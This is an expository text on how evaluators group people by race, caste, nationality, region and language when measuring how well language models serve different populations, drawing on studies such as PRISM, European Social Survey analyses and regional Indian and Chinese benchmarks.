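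The last step is to merge small categories, which can hide a badly served group just as a multiracial category can. OMB requires agencies to label a merged category with the names of its groups instead of "other", so readers at least know which groups it includes. It is also wise to decide which categories to merge before calculating any scores, because an evaluator who has seen the results can unintentionally hide an awkward one by merging categories.

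### Self-descriptions in PRISM

Kirk and colleagues surveyed 1,500 people born in 75 countries. No ready-made list of ethnic groups would have suited them all, so participants described their ethnicity and religion in their own words, giving 264 different descriptions of ethnicity and 137 of religion.

GPT-4-turbo first sorted the participants' descriptions into broad categories. It made some mistakes, such as labeling a participant who answered "american" as "white".

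Two researchers then checked the labels by hand. Many participants had also given a simplified ethnicity to Prolific, the platform that recruited them, so the researchers judged each combination of the two answers, 343 in all. Working independently, they agreed on 94% of the ethnicity cases and 96% of the religion cases, and then discussed their disagreements.

Those figures show that two researchers read the descriptions alike, but nobody asked the participants whether they accepted the result. The percentages are also based on distinct descriptions rather than people, so a phrase that hundreds of participants used counts as much as one that a single person wrote.

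An answer such as "american" remained ambiguous if the participant had not given Prolific an ethnicity. The researchers recorded these answers as "Prefer not to say". This decision is defensible, but it means the category includes both people who declined to answer and people whose answers did not fit the scheme.

The "Other" category contains both people who described themselves as Indigenous or First Peoples and people who described themselves as Middle Eastern or Arab. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that such a category has little real-world meaning, but say they used broad groups to have enough people for statistical comparisons. A developer who saw a low score for "Other" would not know whom to help. Grouping participants by region would not have solved the problem, because 94% of those in the Middle East group came from Israel.

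Kirk and colleagues released the original descriptions along with the coded categories, so other researchers can separate Arab participants from Indigenous ones or test whether a finding holds under a different coding. If participants had chosen from a fixed list, the distinction between these two groups would not have been recorded.

### Criticism of racial categories

Some researchers object to the whole approach. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2020) argues that work on fair algorithms treats race as a fixed attribute of a person, like height, when it is a product of institutions and of how people treat each other. *A Survey of Race, Racism, and Anti-Racism in NLP* (Field, Blodgett and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 79 papers that mentioned race and found that most treated it as a single variable with one correct value for each person.

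The US standard has classified the same people differently over time. It counted Iranian Americans as White in its 1977 and 1997 versions and as Middle Eastern in 2024, and the 2027 American Community Survey will count them as White again. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets the standard, describes its categories as sociopolitical constructs with no biological or genetic basis.

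Hanna and colleagues recommend measuring several aspects of race, including how people identify themselves and how others see them. A survey for a disparity evaluation could ask about both, and the evaluator could then see which answer better predicts a low score.

US categories also work poorly in other countries. "Hispanic" separates a minority from the majority in the United States, but in Mexico it would cover almost everyone and hide the difference between Indigenous people and the rest. The same label can also cover different people in different countries. The British census lists Indian, Pakistani, Bangladeshi and Chinese people under "Asian", while the largest Asian groups in the United States include Filipinos, Vietnamese and Koreans. The earlier study of how language models respond to PRISM participants had a similar problem, because its Black participants mostly came from Africa.

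The usual argument for recording demographic categories is that an evaluator cannot find a disparity between groups without knowing who belongs to them. An experiment in PRISM supports this. Kirk and colleagues simulated letting different sets of 100 people choose one model for everybody. In the US sample, the models that white participants chose seemed to suit the population as a whole better than those chosen by a representative set, but they suited non-white participants worse. Without a record of ethnicity, the researchers would have seen only the improvement. Even a division as crude as white and non-white was enough to reveal the disparity.

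In its draft rule, the Census Bureau argues that the government has used census data against minorities, citing the internment of Japanese Americans. Critics respond that people cannot challenge discrimination without evidence of it, and *The Public Health Cost of Eliminating Race and Ethnicity Data* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) warns that health officials would have less information. The risk of misuse is a reason to protect the records and to keep them no longer than necessary, but abolishing them would leave the discrimination in place and make it harder to detect.

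Benthall and Haynes (2019), in *Racial Categories in Machine Learning*, accept that ignoring race hides inequality, but that using racial categories helps entrench those categories. They suggest detecting patterns of segregation with unsupervised learning, which needs no racial labels, and using the resulting clusters as the groups. This would require data on where people live or whom they know, which opinion surveys rarely include in enough detail. The clusters would also have no census benchmark, and checking whether they matched a legally protected group would require the labels that the method avoids.

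The reply seems right that census categories can help detect disparities. If people discriminate according to official categories, or if text on the internet reflects those categories, a model may well treat people unequally in the same way, so tests should compare its treatment of those groups. But a low score for a racial category doesn't show that race caused it, and there is no particular reason to expect one country's census categories to capture the important divisions in another.

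### Categories for other countries

In India, caste is an obvious category to use. The census has long counted Scheduled Castes, the official term for groups historically subjected to untouchability, and the government decided in 2025 that the next census would record everyone's caste. But only Hindus, Sikhs and Buddhists can legally belong to a Scheduled Caste, so an evaluator who relied on the official list would put a Christian whose family faces the same discrimination in the comparison group. Asking people to describe their own caste, and recording their legal status separately, would avoid this.

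Germany has official figures on people with a migration background, meaning that they or at least one of their parents did not acquire German citizenship by birth. Migration background is easy to establish and works fairly well for recent immigrants. But it includes the daughter of an Austrian and excludes a Black German whose parents were both born German citizens. It would therefore be a poor category for testing racial discrimination, though a better one for testing whether a model explains German bureaucracy clearly to newcomers' families.

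The European Social Survey asks people whether they feel part of the same race or ethnic group as most people in their country. The question can be used in any country because it doesn't list groups and lets respondents judge for themselves whether they belong to the majority. But it puts all minorities in one category, so a test that uses it could miss that a language model serves one of them badly.

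Some countries, such as France, do not ask about ethnicity in their census. An evaluator there can ask survey respondents directly, within the limits of European data law, or combine several indirect signs, as Pew Research Center did. Relying on one sign would be risky. In the United States, birthplace alone identifies about 2 million people of Middle Eastern or North African background, less than two-fifths of the largest estimate, and it misses the US-born children and grandchildren of immigrants.

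Without official figures, there is also no benchmark for weighting the sample, but the choice of weights can have little effect on the measured disparity. Suppose a minority has a mean score of 0.50 and everyone else averages 0.65. If the minority makes up 5% of the population, the population mean is 0.6425 and the group's deviation from it is −0.1425. If it makes up 10%, the mean is 0.635 and the deviation is −0.135. The group is clearly underserved either way, and the evaluator can report both figures.

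## Using nationality to stand for culture

Census categories rarely carry over from one country to another, so evaluators who want to compare many countries often group people by country, a label that every international survey provides. They then treat the people of each country as representing a culture.

A country label can refer to citizenship, place of birth or place of residence. For most people all three are the same country, but for migrants they often differ.

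| Person | Citizenship | Birth | Residence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved from Turkey to Germany as a child, now only a German citizen | Germany | Turkey | Germany |
| Born in Germany to Turkish parents, holds both passports | Germany and Turkey | Germany | Germany |
| German who retired to Spain | Germany | Germany | Spain |
| Nigerian in her second year at a British university | Nigeria | Nigeria | United Kingdom |

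Country of residence suits a test about public services, since the Nigerian student has to deal with British doctors and landlords. Country of birth is a better indicator of where someone grew up, but it is misleading for people who moved as small children. Citizenship is mainly a legal status and can be a poor guide to where someone lives or grew up. Most residents of the United Arab Emirates, for example, are citizens of other countries.

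Dual nationals are hard to classify mainly when nationality is defined by citizenship. If a form allows only one answer, they have to pick a country, and some will name the one whose passport they use most. Allowing two answers is more accurate, but it puts dual nationals in two groups and so makes the groups overlap.

A country's score can depend on whether the evaluator groups people by where they live or where they were born. Suppose a fifth of a country's residents were born abroad and have a mean alignment score of 0.55, while the rest average 0.65. The country scores 0.63 if the evaluator counts all residents, and 0.65 if the evaluator counts only residents born there. That 0.02 difference is enough to reorder countries with close scores.

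### The dispute over national culture

The practice of measuring culture by country owes a lot to Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist who used surveys of IBM employees to score countries on dimensions such as individualism. Researchers have argued since then about whether such scores describe anything real.

Critics point to how much people in the same country differ. Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, pooled 558 studies that used Hofstede's framework and found that about 80% of the variation in cultural values was within countries. *How much does national culture constrain organizational culture* cites Gerhart and Fang's re-analysis of Hofstede's data, which found that country explained only a small percentage of the differences between individuals.

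Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, compared three datasets that measure values in different ways, the largest covering 84,887 people in 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement across countries about which values matter most. People nearly everywhere highly valued autonomy, competence and relationships with others. Only conformity showed the pattern we would expect if each country had its own shared culture.

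Akaliyski and colleagues (2021) defend nations as powerful cultural units around which individuals organise. As Wightman and colleagues summarise their argument, belonging to a nation has a stronger effect than demographic differences within it or religions that cross borders. Minkov and Hofstede make a related case using regions. When regions are grouped by their average values, those of the same country mostly cluster together. If national culture were an illusion, regions with similar values should often come from different countries.

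The two sides rely on different measures. The critics' measure is the between-country share, which is the part of all variation between individuals that country accounts for:

$$\text{between-country share} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}$$

Here $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of the countries' means and $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance of individuals around their own country's mean. The defenders look mainly at whether the means are stable and form a sensible pattern.

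A survey can rank countries reliably by their average scores even when nationality is a poor guide to any one person's score. If 80% of the variation lies within countries and the total variance is 1, the standard deviation is about 0.45 between country means ($\sigma_b$) and 0.89 within countries ($\sigma_w$). Two countries whose means are one $\sigma_b$ above and one $\sigma_b$ below the average would then be 0.89 apart. With 1,000 respondents in each, both means would be accurate to within about 0.06, and a repeat of the survey would almost certainly put the countries in the same order. But if individual scores follow a bell curve, a person picked at random from the lower-scoring country would outscore a person picked at random from the other about a quarter of the time.

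Finding that a large share of the variation in values is within countries is a good argument against guessing a user's values from her nationality, but not against comparing national averages. It also doesn't show whether another label would predict values better. For example, country might account for only 20% of the variation, but gender might account for 1%.

In Quartz's *Why you shouldn’t identify your colleagues with their home country*, Taras says he could predict someone's cultural values fairly accurately from their income, but would probably get them wrong from their nationality. This conflicts with Akaliyski and colleagues' claim that nation matters more than demographic differences. To settle the question for language models, an evaluator needs alignment scores for individuals in many countries, along with each person's income, religion and other demographic details.

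### Country against 15 other attributes

Wightman and colleagues had such data from the European Social Survey, which interviewed 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel in 2023 and 2024. The survey covers everyone aged 15 or over in private households, whatever their citizenship, so country here means country of residence. They put its questions on values and opinions to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek, 20 times each and always in English. They took each model's most frequent answer and left out eight questions that not every model answered. They compared countries with groups defined by 15 sociodemographic attributes, including education, income, occupation, religion and age.

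The models matched people in Sweden best and people in Bulgaria worst. The gap averaged 0.0896 across the ten models. On a question with answers from 0 to 10, this means the models' answers were about one point further from Bulgarians' answers than from Swedes'.

No single sociodemographic attribute produced a gap that large:

| Attribute | Groups compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Country of residence | Sweden and Bulgaria | 0.0896 |
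| Religious denomination | Protestants, and Muslims and Eastern Orthodox | 0.051 |
| Feeling about household income | Most and least comfortable | 0.0385 |
| Gender | Women and men | 0.0095 |

Muslims had the lowest score of any sociodemographic group, 0.035 below the mean. More educated and better-off people generally had higher scores.

The table slightly overstates the importance of country relative to gender. With 30 countries and only two genders, the gap between the highest and lowest groups would tend to be larger for country even if both attributes mattered equally. The share of variation explained is a fairer comparison, and Wightman and colleagues calculated it by testing how well they could predict the scores of people held back from the analysis.

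Country alone explained 7.3% of the variation in individual scores for Mistral Large, 27.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, and between 15% and 22% for the other eight models. That was roughly as much as, or more than, all 15 sociodemographic attributes explained together. Country and the attributes combined explained more, from 27.8% for DeepSeek V4 to 42.8% for Claude Opus 4.7.

These figures do not support replacing country with income. They support using country only weakly, since even 16 labels for each person left more than half of the variation unexplained. For most models, country's share is close to the 20% that Taras and colleagues' result implies for values, though alignment with a model and cultural values are different quantities.

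Countries might still differ only because different kinds of people live in them. In the earlier example of 800 people, giving both countries the same mix of religious and secular people reversed their order. Wightman and colleagues tried the same thing with all 15 attributes. They estimated the probability that someone with a given set of characteristics would live in each country, and then divided each respondent's survey weight by the probability for her own country:

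$$w_p = \frac{\text{survey weight of } p}{\hat{P}(\text{country of } p \mid \text{characteristics of } p)}$$

People who are unusual for their country count for more, which brings every country closer to the same overall mix. If composition explained the differences between countries' scores, those scores should have moved closer together.

The differences between countries hardly shrank. For GPT-5.5, the standard deviation of the country means fell from 0.0249 to 0.0241. The largest relative drop was for Mistral Large, from 0.0168 to 0.0143.

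This result is limited because reweighting needs some people of every kind in every country, and European countries do not all have them. The 15 attributes alone identified a respondent's country 35% of the time, compared with about 3% for random guessing. Religious denomination was the hardest attribute to balance and had the widest gap. Sweden is historically Protestant and Bulgaria mostly Eastern Orthodox, so the two ends of the country ranking look a lot like the two ends of the religious ranking, and there are few Orthodox Swedes to give extra weight to. Some of the remaining country difference could therefore still be religious, but probably not all of it, because adding country to a prediction that already used religion improved it substantially.

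The attributes also had much the same effects across countries. Letting those effects vary by country improved the predictions only moderately. An evaluator in Europe can therefore learn a good deal by reporting results by country and by religion, without a separate score for every combination.

Wightman and colleagues coded migration background mainly from the parents' countries of birth and found that the groups differed by only 0.0068. But their "non-Western" category included people with roots in Russia and Turkey as well as in Africa and Asia, so large differences within it could have cancelled out.

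The results also depend on what the mean represents. Wightman and colleagues chose not to weight countries by population, to keep large countries from dominating the results. Iceland's 842 respondents therefore count for about a third as much as Germany's 2,420, although Germany has more than 200 times as many people. This choice doesn't affect the gap between Sweden and Bulgaria, but it means that each country's deviation is measured from the average respondent rather than the average European.

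### How the choice of questions changes the result

Wightman and colleagues repeated the analysis with 21 questions from the Portrait Values Questionnaire. Each question briefly describes a person, such as someone who thinks it is important to be rich, and respondents say how much they resemble that person. For the GPT and DeepSeek models and Mistral Medium, country explained a much smaller share of the variation than before, both in absolute terms and compared with the sociodemographic attributes. Country remained a much better predictor than those attributes only for Claude Opus 4.6.

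This is probably because the full set includes questions about climate change, gender equality and gay rights, where national politics and media shape people's answers. For example, two people in different countries may both believe that everyone deserves equal treatment but disagree about whether to fine companies that pay women less.

This partly explains the older dispute. Fischer and Schwartz studied broad values, partly with the same kind of questionnaire, and found little sign of separate national cultures. Someone who studied opinions on policy would have found more. Evaluators therefore can't say in general whether country is a good label, because it may work well for one questionnaire and poorly for another, even with the same respondents and models.

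### Dividing India into regions

A national label covers far more variety in a country the size of India than in most European countries, which are smaller. Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026), in *Common to Whom?*, built a benchmark called INDICA to measure how much everyday practice varies between North, South, East, West and Central India. They asked five people in each region 611 questions about things like food, festivals, clothing and gifts, and recorded an answer for a region only if at least four of the five gave equivalent replies. All five regions had an answer to 132 questions, and all five agreed on 52 of those (39.4%).

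Madhusudan and colleagues conclude that everyday cultural knowledge in India is mostly regional. When asked about games at harvest festivals, for example, participants in the South named the bull-taming sport Jallikattu, while those in Central India named kite flying.

Each region had only five participants, and a sample that small can show regional differences where none exist. Suppose that in every region 70% of people would give answer A and 30% answer B. A region's five participants would then reach the threshold for A about 53% of the time and for B about 3% of the time. Among questions where all five regions reached the threshold for one of the answers, at least one region would differ from the others about a quarter of the time.

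The actual figure was 61%, so chance probably does not explain most of the disagreement. Regions with the same split of opinion could reach 61% if that split were more even, at around 60 to 40, but then all five would settle on an answer to only about 1% of questions, and they actually did so for over 20%.

The definition of agreement matters more. Madhusudan and colleagues counted partial overlap as disagreement, so "silk" and "silk and cotton" were different answers to a question about fabrics for celebrations. The 39.4% figure also required all five regions to agree, whereas any two regions agreed on between 60.1% and 68.3% of the questions that both had answered.

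The objection to treating India as one culture also applies, though less strongly, to its regions. South India includes Kerala, Karnataka and Tamil Nadu, which have different languages and festivals. In the East, participants reached a consensus on only 276 of the 515 questions in the final benchmark, compared with 354 in the West. With more participants, an evaluator could use cultural consensus analysis, which tests whether the members of a group share a set of answers. Recruiting them elsewhere would also help, because these participants came from the online platform Prolific and were probably more urban and more fluent in English than most Indians.

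Madhusudan and colleagues gave eight models two tests. In the first, each question named the region. The models gave fully correct answers 13.4% to 20.9% of the time, but most of their other answers were partly correct. In a sample of 100 partly correct answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5, the usual fault was adding too much. Accuracy differed by only three to five percentage points between regions, so this test provides little evidence that the models underserve any region.

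The second test left the region out of the question and offered answers from different regions as options. Unbiased models would have chosen each region's answer about 20% of the time. The models chose Central India's answer 24.7% to 28.8% of the time and North India's 22.4% to 26.1%, while West India's share was as low as 12.9% for one model. The models' knowledge was about equally patchy across regions, but when no region was named, they disproportionately chose answers from the Centre and North. A user in Gujarat, in West India, who asks about "Indian" customs without naming her state would therefore be more likely than a user in those regions to get an answer that describes another region's customs.

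The size of this bias is less certain than the number of responses suggests, because they come from 79 questions, each asked 30 times. Repeating a question doesn't show how the models would answer new ones. The 20% baseline also gives every region equal weight. If an evaluator weighted regions by population instead, favouring the more populous ones would be partly justified.

Almeida Carneiro, Xypolopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *CARTE*, tested 35 models on 3,132 questions about the 13 regions of mainland France and Corsica. Accuracy differed by twelve percentage points between the best-known and least-known regions. Part of this gap may arise because the questions came from different documents and were harder for some regions. The questions cover topics such as transport and the economy as well as traditions, so a low score means that a model has little information about a region, but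 not necessarily that it serves people there badly. The benchmark leaves out France's overseas regions, such as Guadeloupe and La Réunion, where a national label is perhaps most misleading.

### The anthropological objection

Splitting a country into regions still assumes that cultures have borders. AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) object to that assumption in *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, which examines 20 benchmarks of culture and bias from the standpoint of anthropology. Anthropologists treat culture more as something people do, argue over and change than as a list of traits they have. On this view, nation-states are political creations shaped by colonial history and migration, and there is no reason to expect everyone within their borders to share a single way of life.

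The researchers fault six of the benchmarks for treating nations as cultures. SeaExam, for example, puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under one label, and LLM-GLOBE uses Arabic to represent a single Middle Eastern culture. The count of six seems low, because it leaves out NormAd, which sorts rules of etiquette by country. The researchers also picked the benchmarks by hand to show a range of approaches, so the count is weak evidence of how common the problem is.

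They also criticize benchmark designers for treating a few annotators as representatives of a whole culture, when each annotator has a particular class, gender, generation and religion. This criticism applies directly to INDICA. Five South Indians' answers about what they do at a harvest festival don't establish what South Indians in general do.

The critique is persuasive about what culture is, but it does not estimate how much a national label distorts a score. The European results suggest that country captures something that 15 other attributes miss. AlKhamissi and colleagues might not disagree, since they want evaluators to keep the nation as one layer alongside local communities and diasporas.

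In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) report results that seem to support using country labels. They wrote scenarios in which a person's preference conflicts with a local custom, and had models choose between following the custom and allowing the preference. In one, a guest in India wants to start eating while the food is hot, but the custom is to wait for the host. Changing the country shifted the models' choices by 7.8%, compared with 1% for the characters' age and 0.7% for their gender.

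This comparison favors country. Each custom came from the host's country, so changing the host country also changed the situation, while the researchers could change a guest's age without changing anything else. Age and gender are also weak alternatives to country. In the European data, gender made little difference and religion a great deal, but Borah and colleagues did not vary religion, class or caste. Their result shows that models react strongly to the country in a scenario, but not that country is the best way to group the models' users.

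Borah and colleagues' survey of people is more informative. They asked 200 participants from Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States what they would do in such situations and what would be socially appropriate. The country where a scenario took place was the best predictor of whether people followed the custom, and age and gender had no significant effect. But participants agreed with each other least when the scenario took place in their own country.

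One explanation is that people know how varied their own country is and have a simpler picture of others. If so, outsiders asked to write the "correct" answers for a country will agree with each other more than its residents would, partly because they share stereotypes. High agreement between annotators is normally a sign of good data, but for questions about national customs, evaluators have reason to check where the annotators live before relying on it.

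### When to split a country

Borah and colleagues concede that country is a coarse proxy for culture, and nobody in this dispute seems to disagree. Whether it is too coarse depends on the evaluation, and an evaluator can find out by taking these steps in order.

1. **Check whether country is a proxy at all.** A test about visa rules or a national health system is about the country itself. So is a test of whether a model treats people differently when they mention their nationality. These tests need no finer label, except where the rules differ between states or provinces.

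2. **Say which label the data use.** If the survey recorded citizenship, birth and residence separately, the evaluator should keep all three and calculate the scores with and without migrants. A country whose score moves noticeably needs a separate figure for migrants.

3. **Compare country with other attributes on the questions in the test.** The European study shows why results from another questionnaire won't do. If religion explains more of the variation than country, religion should be the main grouping. Country can stand in for religion only to the extent that countries differ in their religious make-up, as the proxy formula showed.

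4. **Give the countries the same mix of people.** If reweighting makes the differences between countries disappear, the evaluator should report the attributes that explain them. If the differences remain, country belongs in the results along with those attributes. Where one kind of person hardly exists in some countries, the evaluator should say that the data cannot separate the two.

5. **Divide the country and compare the parts.** People who live there are the best judges of which division matters. It might be region in India, language in Belgium or religion in Lebanon. A split is worth reporting if the parts differ by more than the margin of error and by an amount that matters next to the gaps between countries.

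Suppose a survey has 600 respondents in one country, 150 in each of four regions. The country's mean alignment score is 0.62 and a neighbouring country's is 0.59, so the first country appears better served. Three of its regions score 0.64, 0.63 and 0.63, but the fourth scores 0.58. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, the fourth region is 0.053 below the other three combined, with a margin of error of about 0.028. The evaluator should split the country's results by region, because this difference exceeds both its margin of error and the gap between the two countries.

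With 15 respondents in each region, the same four scores would have a margin of error of about 0.09, so the difference could easily be due to chance, although the regions might still differ. The evaluator could publish the national score with a warning that regional differences are unknown, but if residents expect one region to differ from the others, it would be better to recruit more people there before publishing.

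## Using language to stand for a population

Many evaluators sort people by language instead of country, or treat the two as the same thing. In *CultureMINE* (2026), a survey of research on culture in language technology, 72.8% of the papers used language as their main proxy for culture and 22.2% used a country or region. Among papers that compared at most ten languages, over half included English and about a third included Chinese, while 104 of the 113 languages appeared fewer than 20 times.

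A "language group" can mean four things. For example, a woman in Lima might have grown up speaking Quechua, answered an opinion survey in Spanish, and typed to a chatbot in English at work.

| Meaning of "language group" | Her group | What it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Language of the prompt | English | Testing whether a model works equally well in every language |
| First language | Quechua | Testing how well a model serves a community of speakers |
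| Language of the survey | Spanish | Checking whether translation changed people's answers |
| Main language of the country | Spanish | Comparing whole populations |

Evaluators often switch between different meanings of a language label. Someone might ask a model survey questions in Spanish, compare its answers with those of everyone surveyed in Peru, and report how well it matches "Spanish speakers". A woman surveyed in Peru would count as one of them even if Spanish were neither her first language nor the language she uses with the model.

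### Who disappears

Languages and populations do not match one to one. According to Liu and colleagues, the World Values Survey's latest questionnaire was available only in Spanish in 12 countries and territories, and only in Arabic in seven. People could answer in Chinese in mainland China, Taiwan, Hong Kong, Macau, Singapore and Malaysia, and in English in places as different as Australia and India. Some countries had questionnaires in several languages, including six in India and seven in the Philippines.

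The survey is most likely to miss speakers of minority languages. It requires translation only into languages that at least 15% of a country's population speak as their first language. Peru's questionnaire was only in Spanish, so Quechua speakers had to answer in Spanish or not at all.

Grouping people by language puts bilingual people in whichever group matches the language they used. A Singaporean who speaks English and Chinese could be counted in either group. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by studying only countries with a questionnaire in a single language. That was sensible for their experiment, but it excluded places where many people are bilingual.

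A test that uses language to stand for a population counts second-language users as part of the larger group whose language they use. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara found that models gave worse answers to people with weaker English, but an evaluation that put all English prompts together would not show this.

### A two-by-two example

Suppose an evaluator tests a model on questions about Mexico and Spain, and asks every question in both Spanish and English.

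| | Asked in Spanish | Asked in English | Both languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about Mexico | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Questions about Spain | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Both countries | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

An evaluator who reports only "Spanish 0.75, English 0.71" shows the language difference of 0.04 but hides the country difference of 0.10. From those two scores, the model seems to serve Spanish speakers well, even though it scores lower when a Mexican asks about her own country in Spanish (0.70) than on questions about Spain in English (0.76).

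The averages can also mislead about language. If 90% of the Spanish questions concerned Mexico and 90% of the English questions concerned Spain, the Spanish average would be 0.71 and the English average 0.75. The model would appear to do better in English, even though it does better in Spanish on questions about each country.

An evaluator with only two of the four cells could not separate the effects of country and language. Questions about Mexico in Spanish score 0.06 lower than questions about Spain in English. This gap is the country difference of 0.10 minus the language difference of 0.04, but the evaluator would see only the 0.06.

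### Asking about the same country in different languages

Ying, Tang and colleagues (2025) built a larger version of this table in *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models*. They used everyday questions from BLEnD, such as which snacks are common among children, to create 500 questions for each of 19 combinations of language and place. The English questions covered seven places. The questions in Chinese, Spanish, Indonesian, Korean, Persian and Sundanese each covered the United States and one place where people speak the language.

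They tested eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and found that language and place both affected scores. In Spanish, seven of the eight models did better on questions about the United States than on questions about Spain. Llama-3-8B scored 74.5% on the United States and 58.9% on Spain, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores differed by only one percentage point.

Asking in the local language often raised scores. Scores on questions about China were on average 8.8 points higher in Chinese than in English, and scores on questions about Indonesia were 15.7 points higher in Indonesian. For Iran, scores were 0.95 points lower in Persian than in English. Some of the gains may come from the scoring, since the accepted answers came from local people and their English translations could leave out valid answers. The study used only one place per language, so its Spanish results don't cover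 Mexico.

Using local languages instead of English mostly lowered accuracy in a test of official statistics. In *NaijaFacts*, Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026) asked eight models 100 questions about population and health in Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. They asked each question in English, Nigerian Pidgin, Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba. Average accuracy was highest in English and lowest in Yoruba for all three countries.

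| Country in the question | English | Yoruba | Loss in points | Share of English score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50.2% | 26.6% | 23.6 | 47% |
| United Kingdom | 49.2% | 27.5% | 21.7 | 44% |
| Nigeria | 20.1% | 11.2% | 8.9 | 44% |

Afolabi and colleagues conclude that testing in a language other than English lowers scores most where a model knows more to begin with. This is true in percentage points, but the models lost nearly the same share of their English score in each country. Both descriptions are defensible, which is a good reason to publish the score for every combination of country and language. An evaluator who tested only in Yoruba would have found a difference between countries of about 16 points instead of 30.

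The 30-point figure is less certain than it would normally be with 100 questions, because 81 of the Nigerian answers come from a single survey report. A model that had learned that report's tables could have answered most of the Nigerian questions.

Why would the local language help in one test and hurt in another? Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, suggest that two effects pull in opposite directions. Models generally handle English better, but they may find local knowledge more easily in the language in which people write about it. To separate these effects, the researchers compared questions about local culture with questions that need no local knowledge. For each model they calculated

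$$\text{knowledge gap} = (\theta_{\text{local}}^{\text{cultural}} - \theta_{\text{English}}^{\text{cultural}}) - (\theta_{\text{local}}^{\text{neutral}} - \theta_{\text{English}}^{\text{neutral}})$$

where $\theta$ is the model's estimated ability on one kind of question in one language. The estimates come from a statistical model that also allows for some questions being harder than others. For Telugu and Nepali, using the local language instead of English lowered ability by 1.22 on neutral questions but only 0.27 on cultural ones, so the knowledge gap was 0.95 in favour of the local languages. Across 13 languages, it favoured the local language in 98% of the combinations of model and language.

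Translation may account for part of this. The neutral questions were translated from English into the local language, and the cultural ones from the local language into English. If translation makes questions even slightly harder, both sets of translations increase the knowledge gap. Native speakers checked the cultural translations, which should limit the problem.

The knowledge gap can help a developer decide what to fix, but it does not measure how well the model works for users. On the study's scale, a loss of 0.27 would lower a score of 60% to about 53%, and a Telugu speaker would experience that lower performance whatever the cause.

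### Advice and opinions

Most questions people ask a chatbot don't mention a country, but the language of the prompt can still change the answer. For *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) wrote 20 requests for advice on subjects such as sleep, investing and job interviews. They gave these requests to five small and medium-sized models in English, Chinese, Hindi, Brazilian Portuguese, Swahili and Hebrew, and collected ten answers per question in each language. Another model scored the answers from 1 to 5.

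All five models did best in English, and their answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew were consistently worse than those in English, Chinese and Portuguese. To check that the scoring model was not marking answers down just for being in Hindi, Jain and Chopra had some answers translated between Hindi and English. English answers translated into Hindi still scored higher than Hindi answers translated into English.

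The cultural content of the answers changed too. Jain and Chopra had the answers translated into English and asked the scoring model which of six cultures each one reflected. It usually picked the culture associated with the original language. This probably overstates the effect, because the scoring model could not answer "none". The questions were also not entirely neutral, since one gave a house price in lakhs, an Indian unit of 100,000.

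A separate test avoids these problems. Jain and Chopra translated more than 750 benchmark questions about 29 regions and found that the accuracy of one model, Qwen3-14B, varied significantly with the language. Adding random text to the questions made no comparable difference.

An evaluator can't treat a translated prompt as the same test in another language. If a model recommends different investments when prompted in Hindi, a quality score alone won't show whether the advice is worse or better suited to someone in India.

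Prompt language also affects how closely a model matches a country's opinions. Durmus and colleagues found that translating questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not bring their model closer to speakers of those languages. Liu and colleagues got a different result when they asked eight models to estimate the percentage of people who would choose each answer. They tested ten countries, eight languages and three prompting methods. Switching from English to the language of the survey improved the match in over 82% of the 240 combinations of model, country and prompting method.

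When the prompt did not name a country, the average gain was 0.028 for Vietnam, 0.024 for China and 0.020 for Germany, but only 0.001 for Uruguay. For comparison, DeepSeek-R1's scores for the United States and Egypt differed by 0.112.

Liu and colleagues suggest that a prompt in Spanish may produce the average opinion of Spanish-speaking countries instead of Uruguay's. This is plausible but doesn't fit all their results. The gain for South Korea was 0.008, about the same as for Argentina, although no other country in the survey had a Korean questionnaire. Russia gained more, 0.018, even though people in four other countries could also answer in Russian.

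The language of a prompt seems to affect the models' answers beyond indicating the user's country. Telling the models in English to answer as Germans raised the score for Germany by 0.020, as much as asking in German did. Doing both raised it by 0.036, nearly the sum of the two effects. If German had mattered only as a clue to the country, it should have added little when the prompt already told the models to answer as Germans.

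*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) also tested prompt language with and without a named country, using 101 questions and 13 language-country pairs. Naming the country often changed the answers substantially, but didn't always move them closer to those of people in that country. A test that varies only the prompt language therefore can't show how a model would treat someone who says where she lives.

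### Differences within one language

In the Mexico and Spain example, a model was assumed to do much worse for one Spanish-speaking country than another, but real differences of this kind can be much larger. For *RegioZH*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) had local people write 2,607 multiple-choice questions about expressions used in five Chinese-speaking places. In Malaysia and Singapore, for example, the words for "kick a ball" can also mean the chocolate drink Milo. Eleven models and a group of people answered the questions.

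| Place | Models' average | People | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 60.9% | 83.4% | 22.5 |
| Mainland China | 58.1% | 85.6% | 27.5 |
| Malaysia | 54.2% | 78.1% | 23.9 |
| Hong Kong | 39.4% | 81.5% | 42.1 |
| Singapore | 31.5% | 79.5% | 48.0 |

A single "Chinese" score of about 49% would hide the 29.4-point gap between Taiwan and Singapore. Judging by the human scores, harder questions explain little of the low scores for Singapore and Hong Kong. Malaysia's lower score does seem to reflect harder questions, since the gap between models and people was smaller there than in mainland China.

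The best model also depended on the place. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 80.8% for Hong Kong, compared with 61.5% for GPT-5.1, but GPT-5.1 was 15 points ahead for Singapore. A developer choosing a model for "Chinese users" would need to know where those users are.

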